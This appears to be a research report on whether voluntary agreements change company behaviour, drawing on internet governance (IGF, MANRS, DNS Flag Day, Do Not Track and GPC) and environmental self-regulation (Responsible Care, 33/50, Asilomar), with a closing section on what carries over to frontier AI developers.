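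They write that the forum's debate on gender-based violence online "sparked action by the private sector". To support this, they quote a civil society participant and former member of the forum's advisory group, who said the work "did make platforms aware that they need to be more concerned" and called it an opportunity to engage with platforms. Awareness and engagement are part of discussion, and the participant does not mention any action. They do not name a platform that responded or say what it changed or when, and nobody from a platform confirms the claim in the study.

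An interviewee from Microsoft gave better testimony, saying the forum's "most tangible impact" was its influence on the Christchurch Call, a pledge on terrorist content that governments and companies launched in May 2019. But the conversations the interviewee cited took place in Berlin that November, after the Call had launched. They were about the roles different groups should play, and the interviewee did not describe a change to any product.

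In the most detailed example, Brazilian legislators attended the Berlin meeting, heard about Europe's plans to regulate platforms, and met Brazilian experts whom they later invited to early drafting meetings. About a year afterwards, one of the legislators wrote a bill on disinformation. A forum might plausibly affect companies this way eventually, but the study describes only a draft, and if such a bill passed, companies would be responding to a law rather than to the forum.

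### How many of the changes concern products?

Caeiro and colleagues list seven impacts in their summary, and only the one on online harms directly concerns companies' products. The rest involve infrastructure, public policy, or the forum's own network and agenda.

The study also describes one case of a company losing a product. In 2016, India's regulator banned Free Basics, a Facebook service that gave people free access to selected websites. A youth participant recalled newcomers arguing at the forum for net neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all traffic equally. Caeiro and colleagues say that the ban "correlates" with such discussions, but the workshop they give as an example took place in 2018, two years after the ban. Even if the forum did influence the ban, the regulator's decision removed the product.

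In a report, ICANN and the Internet Society present twelve cases, about four of which depend heavily on what companies do: making software accept domain names in non-Latin scripts, securing the routes that data takes, protecting domain name lookups from forgery, and encryption. They write that a set of routing security norms grew from nine network operators to more than 1,000 participants within a decade, and that 93% of top-level domains (endings such as .com) now have the protection against forgery. These are real changes in technical practice, but engineers developed the domain name protection at a separate standards body, and the Internet Society launched the routing norms itself. The forum's part was to host sessions that raised awareness, and the report does not identify a company that adopted either measure because of a session.

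Neither report documents a company that built, changed or withheld a product because of something its staff heard at the forum. This is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem, because neither report drew on company records. Only eight of the 48 interviewees in the 2024 study came from the private sector. One, from Google, said that just listening in a meeting produced "pages of things to do", but the study does not follow up on whether Google did any of them. The research would almost certainly have missed a fix that an engineer made quietly after a conversation in a corridor.

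### Who supplied the evidence

Many of the people vouching for the forum had an interest in it. At least 14 of the 48 interviewees had close ties to the forum or to organisations that promote it. Two worked for its secretariat, four were affiliated with the Internet Society or its Ugandan chapter, one was from ICANN, and seven represented youth initiatives. The interviewee who remembered 12 African exchange points was from the Internet Society, and the two from the secretariat called the spread of national forums a concrete example of global impact. These insiders may well be right, and they know things that outsiders don't, but the study gives no independent source for several of their claims.

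ICANN and the Internet Society also have a stake in the 2025 report. ICANN's authority rests on the idea that companies, engineers and civil society should govern the internet alongside governments, and the forum is the main place where the UN puts that idea into practice. The two organisations released the report six months before the UN decided the forum's future. Internet Society's *Launch of New Report on IGF Impact* (2025) presented the moment as a choice between this shared model and "centralized, government-led approaches". ICANN or the Internet Society runs several of the programmes that the report uses as cases. The two organisations concede that the forum's impact is "difficult to trace" because other people carry out the work elsewhere, but the press release, Internet Society's *What Held the Internet Together for 20 Years* (2025), promised "clear evidence" of what cooperation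 had achieved.

Neither report has a comparison group. One would be hard to find for the global meeting, since participants came from 178 countries in 2023. National forums would be easier to compare because they started in different years. Researchers could check whether countries were more likely to gain internet exchange points or community network licences soon after their first national forum than countries that did not yet have a forum. Countries with active internet communities would probably get forums and these other developments early, so the comparison could exaggerate the forums' effect, but it would be much better evidence than success stories.

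### A talking shop?

Critics usually call the forum a talking shop, and some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who want it to succeed. In April 2026 a working group of the forum's own advisory body organised a webinar, where David Souter, an expert on technology and development, asked how much the forum affects thinking in major governments, the World Bank or the boardrooms of leading technology companies. A member of one dynamic coalition said that few people know about the work done between meetings and that it rarely influences policy. Cassa and Esterhuysen, who wrote their paper after the webinar, describe the forum's annual messages as extracts selected overnight from workshop organisers' submissions. They judge this process inadequate for a document meant to influence other institutions.

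These complaints are old. By 2012, a UN working group had called for more tangible outcomes, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026) records that governments were still asking for more substantive outcomes in December 2025.

Defenders reply that the forum is useful because it lacks decision-making power. Several interviewees told Caeiro and colleagues that officials and company staff speak more freely when nobody is negotiating a text. One said that delegations arrive "with their guard down". The best evidence for this view is the contrast with a 2012 treaty conference, where governments negotiated new international telecommunications rules. Talks broke down, and the United States and 55 other countries walked out or refused to sign. The IANA transition, which forum participants discussed at length, ended in agreement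 four years later. The comparison is imperfect because by then the US government had offered to give up its role, which removed much of what other governments objected to.

The defence explains why rivals attend and why they might be candid, but not whether they do anything differently afterwards. An interviewee from a Latin American internet industry group called the forum a good "containment box", because companies can discuss subjects such as content moderation and algorithmic transparency there before regulators take them up. Companies could use that early warning to fix problems or to prepare their lobbying, but the study does not show which they did.

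### Permanent status and the search for better evidence

The UN renewed the forum's mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015. On 17 December 2025, at the end of the twenty-year review known as WSIS+20, the General Assembly made the forum permanent by consensus, although Afnic, the registry for French domain names, reports that many disagreements remained. Governments also asked the forum to involve developing countries more, hold a dialogue among governments that is open to everyone else, and report on its progress every year. The decision shows that governments want to keep the forum, or at least don't object enough to block it, but it isn't evidence that companies behave differently.

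The review also influenced what kind of evidence people collected. The 2024 study, the ICANN and Internet Society report and a paper by the secretariat on the forum's achievements all appeared before the decision and were meant to inform it. At the 2025 meeting, a main session on the forum's impact invited participants to share experiences "that demonstrate the IGF's usefulness", according to the transcript of the Internet Governance Forum's *The Impact Of The IGF in The Information Society* (2025). Cassa and Esterhuysen complain that some past evaluations, which they do not name, "come across as promotional material". The next high-level review is not due until 2035, so evaluators should feel less pressure to promote the forum and be freer to report unflattering results.

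They suggest that the forum pick one or two policy issues, each tied to a specific decision that another body is due to make, and work on them for two or three years. The forum would write short documents for the decision-makers and check whether those readers received and used them. The proposal also includes an independent assessment of the forum, covering what people outside the community know and think of it. This plan would be an improvement because the forum would name its target before the outcome was known, instead of searching afterwards for successes to claim.

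The proposed test is still mostly about policymakers. At the same webinar, Jordan Carter, from Australia's domain name administrator, suggested a session at the 2026 meeting on a single concrete issue, such as age limits for social media. That issue would suit a test on companies, since researchers could record how each platform checks ages before the session and again a year later, while tracking new laws that might explain any change. The next meeting opens in Nairobi on 14 December 2026, according to APC (2026), so researchers should record a baseline now.

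## When have voluntary agreements among engineers changed the internet?

Anyone can check online whether a network has registered its routes, whether a name server answers properly or whether a website sets a tracking cookie. There is therefore much better evidence about the effects of voluntary agreements on these practices than about the effects of discussions at the Internet Governance Forum. Many companies kept their agreements on routing security, the domain name system and the move to newer internet addresses. Most ignored Do Not Track, a browser signal people could use to ask websites not to track them across the web.

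### Routing security

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. Their shared protocol has no way to check whether these announcements are true, so a network that claims someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can divert their traffic. The two main defences are for networks to register their own routes in a public database, ideally one with cryptographically signed records, and to filter out announcements that contradict the records.

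In 2014 a group of operators started the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), which the Internet Society hosts. Internet providers that join must register their routes, filter false announcements from their customers and keep their contact details current. They can also choose to block packets with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to flood victims with traffic. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) was the first independent study of whether members met the main requirements. It notes that the Internet Society sent members private monthly reports but declined to name those that fell short.

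In May 2022, 95% of the internet providers' networks met the registration requirement, which was to register at least 90% of their routes in either kind of database. But most non-members' addresses were registered too. The difference was much larger for signed records, which are harder to get wrong:

| May 2022 | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Address space that met the registration standard | 97.6% | 87.2% |
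| Address space with signed records | 58.2% | 30.2% |
| Medium-sized networks that passed on no routes contradicting signed records | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Large networks that passed on no such routes | 46% (11 of 24) | 36% (31 of 86) |

Medium-sized member networks filtered no better than non-members, and large ones perhaps slightly better. Du and colleagues also report that 83% of member networks fully met the filtering requirement, but that includes 359 networks that carried no customer routes and so had nothing to filter. Of the 435 that did carry customer routes, 69% fully conformed: 101 of 104 small networks, 200 of 307 medium ones and none of the 24 large ones. A single bad route counted as a failure, and only 2.5% of the routes that the median large member passed on were bad.

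Many members were probably already better before they joined, because MANRS (2022) audits applicants before admitting them. Du and colleagues knew when each member joined but did not compare networks' behaviour before and after. They attribute a sharp rise in members' signed records after 2020 to a new programme for cloud companies, whose members included Amazon and Cloudflare. New members can raise an average without any network changing what it does.

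The entry audit also makes the effect hard to measure. A network that fixes its records to pass will look as if it had good records all along, even though MANRS caused the improvement. A fair test would have to start a year or two before each application, which is possible because the public archive of signed records goes back to 2011.

Direct contact did change a few networks. Du and colleagues told six large operators about their faulty routes, and five replied. Two said they had found the cause and would fix it, and the researchers confirmed that they did. Two of the five had not known that the monthly reports existed, and the other three wanted reports that were easier to act on.

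Later measurements are mixed. *Studying Conformance of MANRS Members* (Du, 2023) reports that 85% of members met both main requirements in November 2022. The Internet Society's *Recap* (2025) puts membership at 1,293 and reports that routing security incidents fell by 53% in two years. But the number of addresses with signed records was also growing across the whole internet, by 10% in 2025 and by a similar amount the year before, according to *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review*.

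Progress against forged sender addresses has been much weaker. In *Network hygiene, incentives, and regulation* (2019), Luckie, Beverly and colleagues got 352 blocks of addresses fixed but found roughly ten times as many that still allowed forged packets. They found no evidence that MANRS members were more likely than others to block such packets, as Du and colleagues note. *Martians Among Us* (2025) reports that 6,922 networks were carrying packets in 2023 with addresses that should never appear on the public internet, and 359 of those networks belonged to MANRS.

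### DNS Flag Day

When someone opens a website, a program called a resolver queries the domain's name server for the site's address. An extension called EDNS lets these messages carry newer features. Some name servers, or the firewalls in front of them, ignored any query that used EDNS, so the resolver had to wait and then retry in another way. This slowed lookups and held back new features. But the owners of the faulty servers had little reason to notice, because resolver makers had built in workarounds.

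If one resolver maker had dropped its workarounds alone, its users would have been unable to reach some websites and might have switched to a rival. The makers of four resolvers (BIND, Unbound, PowerDNS and Knot) therefore agreed to coordinate the release of versions without them, with 1 February 2019 as the flag day. Google, Cloudflare and Quad9, which run public resolvers, joined them. Castro recalls in *DNS Flag day, the aftermath* that their support made the rollout faster than expected and gave it "more bite". Knot had never had the workarounds, according to APNIC's *Measuring the impact of DNS Flag Day* (2019), so its makers had none to remove.

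Three months before the date, a test of 23 million domains found that 14.9% were already unreachable and that removing the workarounds would raise this to 20.6%, according to slides from ISC, the non-profit that makes BIND. Two hosting providers accounted for 61% of the additional failures, so a few companies could prevent most of them. The risk was lower for popular domains. Among those that its users looked up more than a thousand times a day, Google expected fewer than a dozen to break.

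The best before-and-after evidence comes from ISC's tests of the million most popular websites. More than 96% passed the basic tests at the start of 2017, and the rest improved very slowly until January 2019, when progress sped up sharply, according to ISC's *dns flag day was it a success*. Just before the flag day, Andrews (2019) wrote in *DNS Flag Day, Friday, Feb 1st, 2019* that owners had already fixed many servers and turned off firewall rules that blocked valid queries. ISC helped organise the flag day it was assessing, but its testing tool was public, and the Swiss domain registry also downloaded it.

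The timing is fairly strong evidence of an effect, because two years of slow improvement were followed by a jump in the month before the deadline, and it is hard to think of another cause. The improvement was at most a few percentage points on popular sites, but the servers that improved were those whose owners had ignored the problem longest.

Server owners had to make most of the changes, though they had not joined the agreement. They fixed their servers because their domains were about to stop working for many people. In its slides, ISC described the method as one that "shifts costs to non-compliant players". The companies in the agreement could not punish one another, but together they controlled software that the server owners depended on.

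A second flag day followed in October 2020. It dealt with a different fault, DNS messages so large that networks split them into fragments. The 2019 results are therefore not evidence about whether the second flag day worked.

### World IPv6 Launch

The original internet address system, IPv4, allows about four billion addresses, which is too few. Its successor, IPv6, allows vastly more, but a device that uses only one system cannot communicate directly with a device that uses only the other. Websites had little reason to offer IPv6 while few visitors could use it, and internet providers had little reason to supply it while few websites offered it.

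After a 24-hour trial of IPv6 in June 2011, the Internet Society organised a permanent launch for 6 June 2012. Websites promised to leave IPv6 on from that day (Internet Society, 2012). Internet providers promised to provide it to all new home broadband customers and a significant portion of existing ones, and makers of home routers promised to turn it on by default. More than 3,000 websites and over 60 network operators took part, according to *And So Begins World IPv6 Launch!* (York, 2012).

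Most of the websites seem to have kept the promise, at least at first. Kühne reports that 42 of 50 participating sites checked in the first eleven days of June switched on IPv6, some a little late. Providers aimed for only 1% of visits from their networks to big websites to use IPv6. By the time of DENOG's *World IPv6 Launch*, a presentation to German network operators, 69 networks had reached an average of at least 0.1%, the level defined as measurable.

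The later growth of IPv6 is hard to credit to the launch. The Internet Society claims that global IPv6 traffic has grown by more than 5,000% since that day, and that some networks have reached 80% or 90% deployment. But IPv6 traffic was tiny at the start, and internet traffic of every kind was growing. The shortage of IPv4 addresses was also getting worse, which gave networks a reason to switch whether or not they had signed an agreement. The launch plausibly brought some deployments forward, but traffic totals can't show by how much.

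### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a line of text that a browser could add to each web page request to signal that the user preferred not to be tracked. Building it into browsers was easy. Microsoft and Apple added it in early 2011 and Google in November 2012, according to the technology news site LWN. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, formed a working group in September 2011 to define the signal and what it should mean.

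Browser makers sent the request, but websites and advertising companies bore the cost of honouring it. Many publishers depend on advertising, as the University of Oxford's *do not track* (2020) points out, and tracking is part of what advertisers pay for. A site that honoured the signal would give up some of that income while its rivals kept theirs, and visitors would rarely notice. This is the restraint game described earlier, in which players still have a reason to break their promises.

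Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, walked out of the Do Not Track group, and that Peter Swire, a co-chair, also left. The final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), acknowledges that some sites might depend on tracking and be unwilling to stop. It details how a browser sends the signal and how a site can reply, but leaves any requirement to act on the signal to rules that others might write.

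Jia (2019) announced the group's closure on 17 January 2019, explaining that "adoption has not proceeded". Apple removed the signal from its Safari browser the next month. By then the signal could work against users, because trackers can use an unusual browser setting to help recognise somebody.

### A similar signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically almost the same. The browser adds a line to each request telling the site not to sell or share the user's data. The main difference is that California's privacy law requires the businesses it covers to obey. By November 2025, four states required businesses to respect GPC, according to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating Global Privacy Control's Not-So-Simple Implementation* counts ten states that required sites to honour GPC or something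 similar by the end of that year. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in a 2022 California case, partly for ignoring the signal.

Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal (2026), in *PrivAudit*, tried both signals on the same websites in mid-2025. They visited 998 sites from California, of which 602 belonged to businesses that the state's law covers. In their privacy policies, 28.7% of the covered sites claimed to honour GPC and 2.1% claimed to honour Do Not Track, while a third explicitly refused to honour Do Not Track. The researchers then counted the advertising cookies that outside companies' scripts set on each site:

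| Fall in third-party advertising cookies | Do Not Track | GPC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered by the law | 8% | 41% | 33 points |
| Sites not covered | 23% | 34% | 11 points |

GPC's advantage was 22 points larger on covered sites, as expected if the law explains the difference between the signals. But uncovered sites responded to GPC almost as much as covered ones. One likely reason is that sites share software. Ten scripts set 58% of the advertising cookies that came from outside scripts, and a supplier that changes its product for California may well make the same change for every customer. In that case, the comparison understates the law's effect.

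The 22-point extra advantage on covered sites shrinks to 9 points when the count includes advertising cookies that sites set themselves. By that broader count, Do Not Track reduced advertising cookies by 34% on covered sites and 44% on the others, so some sites honour it without being forced to. The two groups also differ in more than their legal position, because the uncovered sites include non-profits and government agencies.

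Even with a law, compliance is partial. In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied sites that appeared to sell or share data and that recorded visitors' choices in a standard form. Of these sites, 44% registered a GPC opt-out everywhere they should have in December 2023, and 45% did in April 2024. On the advertising industry's newer system for recording choices, the rate was 15% in April 2024. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) found a rate of about 47% on the newer system by late 2025, using a different sample and a slightly different definition.

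Tracking can continue after the choice is registered. Aziz and Wilson tried several ways of opting out and found that only 5–7% of sites stopped loading tracking pixels (invisible images that report a visit) altogether, while 29–38% loaded at least as many as before. Some of this may be legal, since the law lets a site keep sending data to contractors that use it only on the site's behalf, and those contracts are private.

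Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, conclude that Do Not Track failed because it lacked enforcement and that GPC addresses this. Their co-author Sebastian Zimmeck helped propose GPC, but the comparison by Dawoud and colleagues also supports their conclusion. Dawoud and colleagues also found that an ad blocker, which needs no cooperation from the site, removed 87% of third-party advertising cookies on covered sites.

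### Shared benefit or good design?

The successful agreements all asked for specific actions that outsiders could check, and the flag day and the IPv6 launch also set a single date. Do Not Track had a precise technical format for its signal but no agreed rule for what a site must do on receiving it. Design may explain why some agreements succeeded, but the agreements also differed in who gained from compliance, and the successes alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

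MANRS allows a better test, because it asks the same members to take several measures that protect different networks. Registering a route helps protect a network's own addresses from hijackers. Filtering mostly protects other networks, and so does blocking forged packets. Members are far ahead of non-members on signed registration, barely ahead on filtering and not detectably ahead on blocking forged packets. This is what we would expect if companies mainly do what benefits them.

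This test is still imperfect. Filtering is harder to measure, and small networks see so few false routes that members have little room to do better. Blocking forged packets is optional for internet providers, whereas registration and filtering are both compulsory, so the gap between the two compulsory practices is more informative. The private gain from registration is also not obvious to everyone. *Observable KINDNS* (2022) describes the MANRS practices as a whole as lacking a clear return on investment for operators.

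Companies had been waiting for one another to clean up the domain name system and to move to IPv6, and in each case a common date gave them a reason to stop waiting. Shared benefit can't explain the timing, because resolver makers would have gained from a cleaner system long before 2019, and websites and providers would have gained from moving to IPv6 together long before 2012. So the design of an agreement matters a good deal when companies already want roughly the same thing.

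Design matters much less when compliance costs companies money. Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control (GPC) have nearly the same design, and honoring either means roughly the same companies lose roughly the same income. Yet third-party advertising cookies on covered sites fell by 8% with Do Not Track and 41% with GPC. Overall, shared benefit better explains which agreements held, while design seems to affect how soon companies act.

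Four well-known cases are not a random sample, and it is easy to decide after an agreement succeeds that it served everyone's interests. The flag day only partly fits that explanation. The owners of faulty servers gained little from it but fixed their servers anyway, because the companies that had agreed could make those servers fail. The engineers' forums had no such power over websites that made money from tracking, and most of the pressure on those sites to change came from a state law.

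## What do studies of self-regulation in other industries find?

Some of the best evidence on voluntary commitments comes from American factories, which since 1987 have had to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory covers individual plants, includes companies that stayed out of voluntary programmes, and starts before the main programmes did. Researchers can therefore compare how fast members and non-members reduced their releases before and after a programme began, over a decade or more.

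Companies estimate the release figures themselves, and Harrison warns in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* that a plant can look cleaner just because it changed its estimation method or reclassified some waste. But most voluntary programmes have much worse data. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require any monitoring.

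### Responsible Care

Americans' opinion of the chemical industry worsened during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes list more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code calls for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but leaves the amount to the company. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and when the study came out in 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

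King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies whose plants emitted more than expected were more likely to be members, the opposite of the selection seen in the White House pledges. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members.

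Members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture, so King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time. This removes the effect of any lasting differences between companies, but the estimate of the programme's effect then relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the study. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant.

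King and Lenox also compared how fast companies cut emissions before and after the programme began. After adjustment for size and other characteristics, non-members cut emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster from 1990 than before, while members sped up by only about 2 points. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's effect, though other pressures on non-members in those years could have produced the same pattern.

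In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with selection by looking for reasons a company might join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join Responsible Care. Joining also brings its Louisiana plant into the programme, though nothing has changed in Louisiana. If plants in that position pollute less than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the reason.

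The method fails if events in New Jersey affect Louisiana in some other way. Dow might reuse cleaner technology in Louisiana that it developed for New Jersey, making the programme look more effective than it is, or it might move its dirtiest production there, making the programme look less effective.

In a draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, the main estimate of the effect on pollution per employee ranged from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. Some versions of the analysis found rises of 7–9%. The final study, published in 2013, used more plants and estimated a 15.9% increase in toxicity-weighted pollution.

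In the raw figures, by contrast, toxic air pollution per employee fell faster at members' plants between 1990 and 2000 (11.8% a year) than at other plants (2.6% a year). Members' plants started out dirtier, so they probably had more cheap improvements available. The claim that Responsible Care made pollution worse is somewhat uncertain, because it depends heavily on statistical adjustment and the estimate changed a lot between the draft and the final version. It is much safer to say that the programme did not cut pollution substantially, since neither team found a significant average reduction by any method.

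The programme appears to have done better on accidents than on emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The second estimate is much smaller, but both favour the programme. One plausible explanation for the difference between accidents and emissions is that an accident damages the company's own plant and can damage the whole industry's reputation, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Similarly, members of the routing security agreement did best on the practice that protected their own networks.

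### Did outside auditors help?

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions administered by "informed outsiders". The industry was already moving towards outside checks. When the research made news again in 2002, The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported an industry representative's reply that the association had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

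The association announced a larger reform that year. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes it. Accredited auditors began certifying members in 2005, and every member had to be certified by the end of 2007. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and assessing progress towards them, but did not require any particular level of emissions.

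The new rule applied only to members, so the researchers could compare how members' emissions and those of other chemical companies changed after 2005. The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 plants and finds no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

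These null results don't rule out a modest benefit, since emissions often stay flat for years and then drop when a plant installs new equipment. The programme may also have had less to add as regulation expanded. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with King's more optimistic account in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which cites a federal report that credits King and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

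Certification may work better outside Responsible Care. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, in which certified plants reduced emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference is puzzling because auditors check management systems in both programs. Perhaps companies that choose certification differ from those whose trade association requires it.

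### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 high-priority chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. A company could join by pledging in writing to make a cut of any size. It received a certificate and public recognition, and faced no penalty for dropping out. About 1,300 companies joined. Releases and transfers of the chemicals had fallen 55% by 1995, which made the programme a popular example of successful voluntary action.

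Harrison shows how much of this success remains after some simple subtraction:

| Reduction counted | Share of 1988 releases and transfers |
|---|---|
| Everything up to 1995 | 55% |
| Only after the programme began | 40% |
| Only by participants | 27% |
| Only what participants did beyond the non-participants' rate | 9% |

The last figure is 11% when measured against 1990. Harrison considers even that too high because of selection. Regulation also played a part. Two chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol accounted for 27% of the reductions between 1990 and 1995. The programme may also have prompted some non-participants to act, but releases were already dropping before it began.

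Early statistical work was more favourable. *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993 and found that participation led to a significant decline in toxic releases, after correcting for companies' self-selection into the programme. But *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) studied 19 industry groups up to 1995 and attributed the decline to a trend independent of the programme.

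The main change was how the analysis handled time. Companies joined during a period when releases were falling almost everywhere, so if a model ignores the common trend, reductions that would have happened anyway can be mistaken for effects of the programme. Adding a separate term for each year accounts for whatever all companies had in common that year. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) summarizes the later argument as saying that the programme's effect disappears once the analysis includes these time effects. The two studies also covered different industries and years, so the year terms may not explain the whole disagreement.

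The choice of companies matters too. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, report how far releases of the 17 chemicals fell between 1991 and 1995:

| | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded companies in their sample | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All companies in the EPA's records | 41.8% | 30.4% |

Most of Vidovic and Khanna's analysis concerns 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined. Of these plants, 126 had also made their own commitments to the EPA, and the researchers found that this was not associated with lower releases. The finding is fairly narrow because it only concerns whether a plant's commitment added anything to its parent company's, which could have influenced both groups of plants.

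*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* also uses plant-level participation but reaches the opposite conclusion, that participants reduced their releases significantly faster than non-participants between 1988 and 1995. Vidovic and Khanna point out that an earlier version of that study included plants whose parent companies had never joined. The two analyses therefore measured somewhat different things. It remains disputed whether the programme caused a small share of the 55% reduction or none of it.

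The results of a similar Canadian programme, ARET, were even easier to misread. Each plant could choose its own baseline from any year after 1987, including one when its releases had been unusually high. Participants reported a 67% reduction by the end of 1998, but roughly half of it had happened before the programme started in 1994.

### Reviews of voluntary programmes

Darnall and Sides (2008) combined nine earlier studies covering more than 30,000 firms. The programmes studied included Responsible Care, 33/50, ISO 14001 and a scheme for ski resorts. According to EP Online's *Study* (2008), non-participants performed 7.7% better than participants on measures such as pollution and recycling. Where participants monitored themselves, non-participants did 24% better.

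Darnall attributes the gap to free riding in programmes without outside monitoring. That is probably part of the reason, but programmes with outside monitors differ from the rest in many other ways, and adding auditors to Responsible Care made no detectable difference. Darnall also suspects that the programmes' goals were too weak. A participant could meet every requirement and still do less than a company that had set itself a harder target.

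Other reviews are slightly more favourable. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, conclude that the most effective programmes depend on strong community pressure and the threat of regulation, and that the effects that studies detect are usually small. Morgenstern and Pizer reviewed seven programmes on three continents in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*. They see a useful role for voluntary action while a law is pending, or where a law would be very hard to administer. They write in a related article in *Resources* (2007) that it is hard to argue for voluntary programmes "where there is a clear desire for major changes in behavior".

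### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists in the 1970s changed their behaviour substantially by voluntary agreement. They had just learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, could infect people.

The clearest change came before any large meeting. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to give a common gut bacterium DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. He dropped the plan after other scientists objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses.

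Laboratories appear to have respected the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The scientists also agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments.

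Berg's decision is stronger evidence of an effect than most pledges, because he gave up an experiment he had already planned. The effect of the wider pause is less certain. There was no comparison group, the pause lasted only about seven months, and some laboratories would not have been ready to do the experiments in that time.

The small size of the community must have helped. Few laboratories could do this work, and their leaders knew one another and reviewed one another's papers and grant applications. A scientist who ignored the pause would probably have had trouble publishing the results, and would certainly have had to face colleagues who had waited.

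Funding rules also soon reinforced the agreement. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. Its grant holders had to follow them or risk losing their funding, so their compliance after that date is little evidence of how well voluntary agreements work. Companies that took no NIH money could choose whether to follow the guidelines. The funding rules did not prevent every breach. In 1977 the press reported that a University of California team, racing rivals to copy the rat insulin gene, had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it as safe. The team had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved alternative.

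Critics object to what the meeting left out. The organisers mostly limited the agenda to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. The public had no real part in the decisions, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings and temporarily stopped some of the research at Harvard. The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, but it also meant the scientists settled the questions they were most likely to agree on.

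### What carries over to AI developers

Frontier AI developers are more like chemical companies than like the biologists of 1975, because they sell products and one company's accident could damage the reputation of them all. Their safety frameworks also resemble the Responsible Care codes, since each company describes its own procedures and chooses its own thresholds. The chemical industry's experience suggests that companies can adopt such procedures, and even pass audits, without much change in the outcome that matters. An audit that only confirms that an AI company has a framework and follows it could easily have the same weakness. The accident results are more encouraging, at least for AI risks that would hurt the developer itself.

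The number of AI developers, though, is closer to that of the biologists or the American nuclear operators. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body that one scholar judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The Institute had few members, and government regulation limited competition among them. It could also pass its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. AI developers are few enough to watch one another, but they compete fiercely, and the United States has no AI regulator with comparable powers.

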